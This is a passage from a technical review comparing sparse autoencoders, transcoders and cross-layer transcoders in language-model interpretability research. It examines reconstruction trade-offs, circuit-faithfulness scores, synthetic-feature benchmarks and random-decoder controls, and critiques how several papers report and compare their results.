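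Even with the same target, it isn't obvious which method has the advantage. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) argues that the SAE's task is easier to optimise because the SAE only has to find a sparse code for a vector it receives as input, while the transcoder also has to learn which inputs should activate each latent. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that a skip connection fixes this.

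### The linear path that L0 leaves out

The skip connection is active on every token, but L0 counts only latents. In Pythia-160M, activation vectors have 768 entries, so the skip connection is a matrix of about 590,000 weights. A transcoder with 32,768 latents has about 50 million weights, so matching parameter counts would hardly change the comparison. But 32 active latents can change a reconstruction in at most 32 directions, while the skip connection can use all 768 at once.

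The natural control is an SAE with the same linear path. This path can't start from the SAE's own input, because that is also its target, and an identity matrix would then reconstruct it perfectly with no active latents. It has to start from the input of the MLP block. With $x$ for that input and $y$ for the block's output, the control is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(y) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

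A control that takes less compute is to fit the linear path alone, with an L0 of zero. Suppose it leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and the full skip transcoder leaves 12%. The latents then account for 28 points of the explained variance and the linear path for the other 60. An SAE with an FVU of 15% has a worse score, but its latents explain 85 points. Paulo and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, comparing the skip connection with a linear approximation of the MLP block.

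### Counting latents across layers

A cross-layer transcoder has latents at every layer, and some papers report its L0 as a total across layers while others report it per layer. Ameisen and colleagues report a total L0 of 88 per token for their largest transcoder on an 18-layer model, which is about five for each of the 17 layers of latents. Another group's cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small has an L0 of 12 to 15 per layer, or 144 to 180 in total. Comparing 88 with 12 to 15 would make the sparser transcoder look denser, so papers should give both the total and the per-layer L0.

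Even with the same number of active latents per layer, architectures can differ in how many latents they use to reconstruct each MLP output. Suppose 10 latents are active at each of 36 layers. Per-layer transcoders, which are ordinary transcoders trained one for each layer, reconstruct every MLP output from 10 latents. A cross-layer transcoder can use all 360 for the last layer and an average of 185 across layers. It also needs a separate decoder for every pair of layers that a latent can connect, which makes 666 decoders instead of 36. At equal width, it has almost ten times as many parameters.

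Matching total L0 and width therefore still favours the cross-layer transcoder, so it is useful to also compare the two at equal training compute. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some metrics and about equally well on others. Each cross-layer latent took more compute, but this was offset by needing far fewer latents for the same performance. With equal numbers of latents, cross-layer transcoders did better on all the metrics.

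The advantage may be smaller in other models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced MLP blocks in an image model with both kinds, using the same sparsity rule. The model classified images very similarly with either kind, and the cross-layer transcoder had at most a slight advantage. Both worked well in late layers but poorly when they replaced every layer for every token.

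Both kinds of transcoder should also beat the MLP block's own neurons with the weakly active ones set to zero, a baseline that needs no training. They did so by a wide margin in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, but the baseline is still worth including because *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

### Do skip transcoders dominate SAEs?

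Paulo and colleagues claim that skip transcoders "Pareto-dominate" SAEs on interpretability and on the increase in the language model's prediction loss when a reconstruction replaces the MLP output. They handled the different inputs well by giving all the dictionaries the same target, the MLP output. All used TopK, the same batch size and 8 billion training tokens.

To score interpretability, they had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a description of each latent from examples. It then used the description to judge whether a new text activates the latent (detection) and whether the highlighted words are the ones that do (fuzzing). Guessing would score 50%. The table averages the two scores:

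| Model and $k$ | Score: SAE | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 72.4% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 69.5% | 80.6% | 84.0% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 75.6% | | 86.7% | 0.49% | | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 74.5% | | 82.6% | 1.50% | | 1.00% |
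| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 78.2% | | 82.1% | 1.60% | | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder is better on both measures in every row. The interpretability gap is too large to come from which latents were scored. Paulo and colleagues scored about 500 latents per dictionary, so even if scores varied between latents with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. This calculation doesn't show whether the automated scores measure what researchers care about.

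The loss results are less certain, because the paper doesn't repeat any training run with a new seed. The plain transcoder's loss increase on Pythia-160M rose from 1.23% to 1.46% when $k$ doubled, although more active latents should lower it. If it had fallen by the same proportion as the SAE's, it would have been about 0.88%, and the reported value is almost 0.6 points higher. The cause could be an unlucky run or dead latents, since training used no auxiliary loss to revive them. That difference is larger than the skip transcoder's lead over the SAE on the same model, which is 0.37 points at $k = 32$ and 0.20 at $k = 64$. Training each of these six dictionaries with three seeds would show whether runs vary that much.

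In the paper's appendix, skip transcoders explain more variance than SAEs at all six layers tested in Pythia-160M, by 0.5 to 11.5 points. Plain transcoders explain less than SAEs at five of the six layers and tie at the other. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to come from noise alone, although all the layers share one model and one recipe.

The two gains therefore come from different changes. Most of the interpretability advantage comes from predicting the output instead of reconstructing it, since plain transcoders already have it. But plain transcoders do worse than SAEs on loss, so the skip transcoder's lower loss comes from the linear path. The paper's later statement that "transcoders preserve more of a model's behavior" is true only of the skip version.

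Arranging the loss increases at $k = 32$ by input and linear path shows which experiment is missing:

| Input of the dictionary | Without linear path | With linear path |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output (SAE) | 1.10% | not tested |
| MLP input (transcoder) | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The skip path lowered the transcoder's loss increase by 0.50 points. If it helped the SAE as much, the SAE's loss increase would be 0.60%, lower than the skip transcoder's. It might help less, since an SAE already has access to the linear part of its target. Until someone tests an SAE with a skip path, the results can't show that transcoding itself gives a better trade-off on both axes.

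The interpretability score also covers only the latents, so a model can score highly without anyone explaining its linear path. Paulo and colleagues leave analysis of that path to future work. They argue, reasonably, that it shouldn't hinder circuit tracing, because other methods already handle linear connections.

The largest improvement in loss is on Gemma, but the SAE baseline there looks weak. At the four layers tested, SAEs explained 16.5% to 21.6% of the variance, while skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs explained at least 76%. An SAE with 131,072 latents whose input is also its target should not do so badly, and a fault in training or scoring could produce these low scores.

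The paper's introduction also lists less feature absorption among the benefits, but the results don't support this. SAEs had the lower absorption score at 11 of the 18 layers where the paper compares them with skip transcoders. The results section describes the two methods as similar and the measurements as noisy.

The table therefore supports only the claim that, at the settings tested, skip transcoders had clearly higher automated interpretability scores and lower loss than SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs. The lower loss was at least partly due to a linear path that the SAEs did not have.

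### A language model with known features

We can't check whether a dictionary has found the correct directions in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows what they are. Korznikov and colleagues built a small five-layer model in which the directions are known and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on each token, so the block's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors.

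They trained SAEs and plain transcoders on the middle layer, with 8,192 latents and the same target. To measure recovery, they found the most similar latent for each true vector and averaged the cosine similarities. Each value below is an average over three seeds:

| Sparsity rule | Error: SAE | Error: transcoder | Similarity: SAE | Similarity: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 8$ | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.464 | 0.709 |
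| TopK, $k = 4$ | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, $k = 16$ | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 8$ | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 8$ | 5.3% | 3.6% | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Seed noise can't explain these differences. The smallest gap in error is 1.67 points, for the Matryoshka rule. The standard deviations there are 0.29 and 0.17 points, so by the formula for three runs of each method, a gap of about 0.54 points would be enough to distinguish the methods from seed noise.

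One objection is that a TopK transcoder with $k = 8$ has the same form as the MLP block it imitates, so it could in principle copy the block exactly. Korznikov and colleagues answer that transcoders also did better with the other four rules, which don't match the block. They add that the test suits SAEs too, because every output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed dictionary. But the block is a wide, very sparse network, much like a transcoder and unlike the MLP blocks of ordinary language models. This may be why plain transcoders reconstruct far better than SAEs here but slightly worse in Pythia. The three seeds also vary only the dictionary training, and all the dictionaries were trained on one layer of one model.

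The test also shows that a low error does not guarantee that a transcoder has recovered the true vectors. The TopK transcoder with $k = 8$ left less than 1% of the error, but its average similarity to the true vectors was only 0.709. By comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.24.

### SAEs and transcoders in an image generator

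In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared SAEs and transcoders under well-matched conditions on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in a few steps. The model processes text and image data in separate streams. For each stream at three depths, they trained three SAEs and three transcoders with different sparsity penalties. Both methods had the same target (the MLP output), architecture and training set-up, and neither used a skip connection.

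Both methods also received the current step number as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. If Mazur and colleagues had given the step number only to the transcoders, they might have credited transcoding with a gain that came from the extra input, which is the same problem as with the skip connection.

In all six cases, transcoders had a "comparable or modestly better" trade-off at matched L0. With three points per curve and no repeated seeds reported, the evidence for "modestly better" is weak. But Mazur and colleagues wanted transcoders for tracing circuits and only needed to check that using them didn't reduce fidelity, and the curves are adequate for that.

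Together with the results from Pythia and from the model with known features, this suggests that plain transcoders have no general advantage or disadvantage in reconstruction. The ranking depends on the model, so researchers can't assume that a ranking from earlier work holds for a different model.

### Cross-Layer TopK and its three rivals

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the active latents in a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest latents at every layer. Despite its name, it applies to a cross-layer transcoder, not a set of per-layer transcoders. Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, keeps the 360 strongest latents across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects the strongest latents across all layers and all tokens in a batch. The fourth rule is JumpReLU. The transcoder had 32,768 latents per layer under all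 four rules.

Only two of the methods ended up at the intended L0 of 360. We can estimate the others' FVU at 360 from the paper's scaling result, $\text{FVU} \propto \text{L0}^{-0.13}$. This gives $29.04 \times (360/289)^{-0.13} = 28.2\%$ for BatchTopK and $32.17 \times (360/452)^{-0.13} = 33.1\%$ for JumpReLU.

| Method | Total L0 | FVU | Estimated FVU at L0 360 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
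| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 28.2% | not reported |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 33.1% | 41.2% |

The adjustment assumes that the exponent applies to all four methods, although Zhuo and colleagues fitted it only to Cross-Layer TopK, at total L0 values from 180 to 720. The ranking of the methods doesn't depend much on this assumption. BatchTopK would need an exponent of about −0.22 to match Per-Layer TopK and −0.32 to match Cross-Layer TopK. JumpReLU stays last with any exponent below zero, because moving it to a lower L0 raises its FVU.

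The comparison of Cross-Layer TopK with Per-Layer TopK is the best controlled, because the two have identical hyperparameters and total L0 and differ only in how they select latents. The gap between them is 0.57 points. By the scaling law, Per-Layer TopK would need about 17% more active latents to close it.

The paper reports no spread for any of these figures, so we can't directly test whether the gap is real. The results by layer make a real effect plausible. Cross-Layer TopK gave up to 14.4 latents to the middle layers, where FVU fell, and as few as 0.9 to the last, where FVU rose, and random variation between runs would be unlikely to match that allocation so closely. But the average counts every layer equally, so someone studying the last nine layers would still do better with Per-Layer TopK.

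Zhuo and colleagues note that large cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. At the fastest speed they report, 0.355 seconds for 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs, one run on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 4,900 GPU-hours. Training two methods with three seeds each would take almost 30,000 GPU-hours. An option that takes less compute is to repeat training only for the smallest dictionary in their scaling study, which has a quarter of the latents, and report the spread across those runs.

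The results for the other two methods depend more on the recipe. Zhuo and colleagues attribute BatchTopK's poor result to the thresholds that replace batch selection after training. During training, with batch selection, its FVU was 26.98%, slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK's. They estimated a threshold for each latent by averaging its smallest selected value over many batches. This average leaves out batches in which the latent never activated, so the thresholds for rare latents are too high and fewer latents activate on new text.

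That explanation is convincing, but the problem may be this way of setting thresholds rather than BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues' original procedure sets a single threshold for all latents, which would avoid this bias against rare ones. Another fair test would be to lower the thresholds until L0 on new text reaches 360. Neither option requires retraining the transcoder.

JumpReLU had its own penalty settings but shared the learning rate and schedule of the TopK methods. Zhuo and colleagues say that its penalty fades as L0 approaches the target, so L0 stalled at 452. They also found that too strong a penalty killed many latents, and that finding a good strength took repeated runs. They are right that the extra active latents helped JumpReLU, and the difficulty of tuning it is a disadvantage.

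Still, a baseline with 41.2% dead latents is weak. The paper's other scaling result, that FVU is proportional to width to the power of −0.16, allows a rough estimate of their effect. If dead latents only make the dictionary narrower, reviving all but the usual 3% would lower JumpReLU's estimated FVU at L0 360 from 33.1% to about 30.6%. JumpReLU would still be last, but its gap to Cross-Layer TopK would shrink from 6.1 points to 3.5. It was also trained with a different penalty from the one Ameisen and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show how their version of JumpReLU would have done.

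These FVU values aren't comparable with those in other papers either. Zhuo and colleagues exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text, and average the FVU over the 36 layers. Both choices are reasonable if they are applied to every method, as they were here.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to trace circuits, Zhuo and colleagues also scored the circuits. They used two measures from Ameisen and colleagues, both calculated from an attribution graph. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the predicted next token. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. To calculate the scores, we take the absolute strength of every connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of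 these values, the influence of one node on another along all paths is an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the prediction that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the prediction more.

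Suppose a prediction gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error node, and the latent gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The completeness score is the weighted average of 0.9 for the prediction (weight 1) and 0.8 for the latent (weight 0.9), which is about 0.85. The replacement score is usually the lower of the two because it multiplies the non-error fractions along a path.

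| Method | Total L0 | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |

These scores are averages over the same 100 prompts for every method. This allows a paired test, but the paper doesn't report how much the differences between methods vary from prompt to prompt. Cross-Layer TopK's lead of 0.04 over Per-Layer TopK on replacement would be reliable if those differences had a standard deviation below about 0.20, which is quite likely for a score between 0 and 1. Its lead of 0.008 on completeness would require a standard deviation below 0.04, which is less certain. Only retraining with new seeds can show whether Cross-Layer TopK would lead again.

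JumpReLU comes second here despite having the worst FVU. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that its larger number of active latents gives influence more paths that avoid errors. BatchTopK doesn't fit this explanation well, because it matches Per-Layer TopK on replacement with 71 fewer active latents and a higher FVU. Freedom to move latents between layers may instead raise the score, since only Per-Layer TopK lacks it. Scoring all four methods at an L0 of 360 would help separate the two explanations.

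Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This doesn't mean its transcoders are better than those of Zhuo and colleagues, who used a much deeper model and kept only prompts where the model predicted the right token without being too sure of it, and where that token was rare and hadn't already appeared.

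Shorter paths also raise the replacement score. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders had similar completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path from input to prediction had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If each step keeps 80% of the influence in the cross-layer graph and 78% in the per-layer one, paths of those lengths keep 60% and 40%, close to the replacement scores. This calculation is only suggestive because it combines two prompts, but much of the cross-layer transcoder's higher score may come from having fewer steps, which is good only if the language model also takes fewer steps.

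### Circuits that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post by Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), argues that the missing steps are sometimes real. They built a network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent at the second layer. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table from inputs to final answers. Per-layer transcoders also had perfect reconstruction, but kept the two steps.

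Both transcoders would have an FVU of zero, so a trade-off curve could only rank them by L0. Sparsity penalties encourage the shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers with little added penalty, and with none under TopK. In the JumpReLU version, the penalty depends on the length of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles that length, while using four separate latents would quadruple the penalty.

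Evidence from real language models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 under matched conditions. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while in the per-layer version the number was similar across layers. Cross-Layer TopK shows a milder form of the same shift, with 13.8 latents at layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 at the last layer. But its allocation peaks at layer 16, so most of the allocation seems to follow how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

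On Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such latents and suggested pure memorisation. However, the two transcoders came from different teams, so training differences may explain some of the disagreement. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be the correct one in this case, while a commenter objected that the cross-layer transcoder may simply have missed one feature.

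Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one on a network that computes the absolute value of each element of its input separately. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent just for that input, because one active latent is sparser than three. The original network had no such mechanism. Olah observes that this concern came with the move from SAEs to transcoders, since an SAE isn't meant to describe how the model computed an activation.

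Olah also notes that a per-layer transcoder can't diverge far from the model, because it has to match the model after every step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since latents from much earlier layers can produce a layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. In one of their examples, a seven-step chain through latents for Copenhagen in the per-layer graph was reduced to latents at the first layer in the cross-layer graph. This makes the graph easier to read but hides any real interaction along the chain.

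A comparison of the two kinds should therefore report L0 for each layer and test the circuits on the original model. Lange and colleagues suggest blocking the connection between two layers. If the behaviour depends on a result that one layer passes to the next, blocking the connection should break the behaviour, and a circuit that omits that step is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test, changing activations in both the original model and the replacement built from the transcoder. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

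Changing the penalty may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. Lange and colleagues proposed penalizing a latent separately for each layer it writes to, but had not tested it. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how L0 was spread over the layers.

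## Checking whether a better curve means better features

A new method can pass every test described so far and still give researchers worse latents, because a dictionary can improve on both axes of the curve by splitting concepts in ways that make little sense to people.

### How absorption improves the curve

Feature absorption is the clearest case. It affects pairs of concepts in which one implies the other, such as "pig" and "mammal", an example from Karvonen and colleagues. Suppose a model's activation has two entries, the first for mammals and the second for pigs, so that "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and "pig" is $(1, 1)$. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

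| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | "mammal", direction $(1, 0)$ | "mammal except pig", direction $(1, 0)$ |
| Second latent | "pig", direction $(0, 1)$ | "pig", direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ |
| Latents active on "dog" | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on "pig" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "pig", before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 2 | 1.41 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can learn the absorbed version. If the first latent computes the first entry minus the second, its value is 1 on "dog" and 0 on "pig". In a dictionary with 1,000 such pairs, where each narrower concept appears on 1% of tokens, absorption would lower L0 by 10 without changing FVU. This is a Pareto improvement, but anyone who used the first latent to find mammals would miss the "pig" tokens.

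The gaps are harder to predict in real dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them but misses an arbitrary 5%.

Absorption should decrease when more latents can be active, and scores from Ghosh and colleagues are consistent with this. In two BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, absorption fell from 9.3% at an L0 of 80 to 2.5% at an L0 of 160. But sparse probing with one latent got worse, with the score falling from 0.765 to 0.704. Comparing downstream scores therefore requires matching L0 as much as comparing FVU does.

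### SAEBench's downstream results

SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics: loss recovered, automated interpretability (autointerp), sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, absorption and unlearning. The unlearning metric tests whether suppressing some latents makes a model worse at biology questions while leaving its other knowledge intact. Karvonen and colleagues trained and scored more than 200 SAEs.

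On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), mainly at L0 between 40 and 200. Yet they recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a team choosing by the trade-off curve would have rejected them. Similarly, Gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-anneal SAEs but consistently did worse on absorption.

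Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents also had mixed effects. Loss recovered and autointerp generally improved for every architecture, but absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most also did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wider dictionaries split concepts into narrower pieces, which the nested Matryoshka design discourages.

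Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead, and ReLU SAEs, which were worst on loss recovered, were best at sparse probing with one latent. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to small models having weaker representations of the concepts being tested, such as professions. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that a ranking of SAEs on one model may not hold on another.

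### Dictionaries with known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare latents with the true features. Each activation in *SynthSAEBench* has 768 entries and is a sum of features drawn from a set of 16,384. Many of these features form hierarchies like the one for mammals and pigs, and some tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

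The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. One pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates F1, which is high only if the latent activates on most tokens that have the feature and few that don't. Both are necessary because a latent can have the right direction and still fail to detect the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* counted latents whose direction closely matched a true feature but which never activated when that feature was present. These latents made up 9% of the matches in a well-trained SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

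In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstruction but the best recovery on both measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were close to each other on every measure. All of these figures are averages over five seeds at each L0, and results barely differed between seeds.

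The benchmark also suggests why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well. When *SynthSAEBench* packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the other architectures explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its feature recovery got worse. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the remaining error. Making features occur together more often had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1.

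The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the activations with the correct labels. The data satisfies the main assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sums of separate directions, so a failure of that assumption can't explain the shortfall.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports a similar test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in which each SAE was given the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, so they would have looked equally good on a trade-off curve. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

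They also ran the four architectures on *SynthSAEBench*'s data, measuring recovery by the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. These are the results with 20 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 |

The two columns rank the SAEs in the same order, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction would also have chosen the one with the best recovery. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as further evidence that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery, which is true of the absolute values. Matryoshka comes last on recovery, whereas *SynthSAEBench* ranked it first, but the two studies used different training settings and measures of recovery. *SynthSAEBench* also found that Matryoshka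 SAEs had problems with dead latents at low L0, although in Korznikov and colleagues' test they were still last with 100 active latents. Both Matryoshka's advantage and the conflict between reconstruction and recovery may therefore depend on careful tuning.

### Testing the benchmarks against the truth

Chanin, who co-wrote *SynthSAEBench*, used its data to check the downstream benchmarks. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, from five architectures at seven L0 values, and scored them on artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The test excluded autointerp and RAVEL because they need real language. A valid benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the order of their true recovery. As a control, Chanin also scored the SAEs on features outside the 4,096 most common, which they should not have learned. Scores on these rarer features should not correlate with true recovery.

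| Benchmark | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The values are rank correlations with the similarity between latents and true features. Sparse probing does well and can identify a bad SAE, but its scores saturate, which makes good SAEs hard to tell apart. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

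TPP had no correlation with recovery at its usual setting of 10 latents, and at every setting it tracked the control features better than the features it should have tracked. SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents, but it scored a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for a concept, so deleting 10 also removes unrelated information. This would fit SCR's negative correlations when it deletes hundreds of latents. Across three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

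On a real language model, SCR and TPP both fell as training progressed when measured with 500 latents. Even with 10 latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, at rates equivalent to drops of 0.10 and 0.05 over the full 1.5 billion tokens. Some real qualities get worse with training, so such a decline doesn't prove that a metric measures something other than quality, although Chanin treats it as proof. In one series of SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues, for example, absorption was 21% after 50 million tokens and 28% after 500 million, at similar L0. The results on artificial data are stronger evidence, and they support Chanin's advice to avoid both benchmarks.

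Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka wins on three SAEBench metrics instead of five. One of these is absorption, the defect its design targets. The other two are RAVEL and sparse probing, and Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing separated the architectures only weakly.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Researchers can check whether a benchmark gives lower scores to dictionaries that have learned less, even when the true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same data with the same settings. The frozen-decoder version keeps the decoder's random initial directions while the encoder trains. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction change, but only while its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at or above 0.8. The frozen-encoder version keeps the encoder's random directions and trains only the activation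 thresholds and the decoder.

These are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The causal editing score comes from RAVEL.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
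| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Neither the frozen-decoder SAE nor the soft-frozen one comes close to fully trained SAEs on both probing and editing, although the abstract reports that these baselines "match" them. The abstract cites the frozen decoder's score for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and the soft-frozen decoder's score for editing (0.73 against 0.72). The soft-frozen SAE also came close on autointerp, with 0.88 against 0.90 in a single run.

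Korznikov and colleagues' own tests also qualify the headline result. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Two of the restricted versions failed, explaining none of the variance, which makes the trained SAEs' record look slightly stronger than it is. But the tests used only three seeds, so some of the 19 non-significant results may hide real differences.

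The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The best match among 73,728 random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a soft-frozen direction almost never gets within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, but it could still learn a good deal about one. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the highest possible similarity to something learned from 0.6 to 0.31. This lowered explained variance to 69.1%, but the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

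The results still show that high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of good features. A gain of 0.03 in one-latent probing is as large as the difference between a trained SAE and one with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They did not test transcoders, and no direct published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

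### The shuffled decoder

A simpler control from Chanin's audit helps explain why a random decoder lowers scores so little on some benchmarks. Chanin took a public SAE and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents. Every latent still activated on the same tokens but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. A second control used random weights throughout, with a threshold that gave it the same L0.

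| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three benchmarks gave the broken SAE the same score as the original because they depend only on when latents activate, not on the decoder. A trade-off curve would have exposed the fault. If the shuffled directions are unrelated to the correct ones, the squared error is roughly the sum of the squared lengths of the target and the reconstruction, which would put FVU near 200%.

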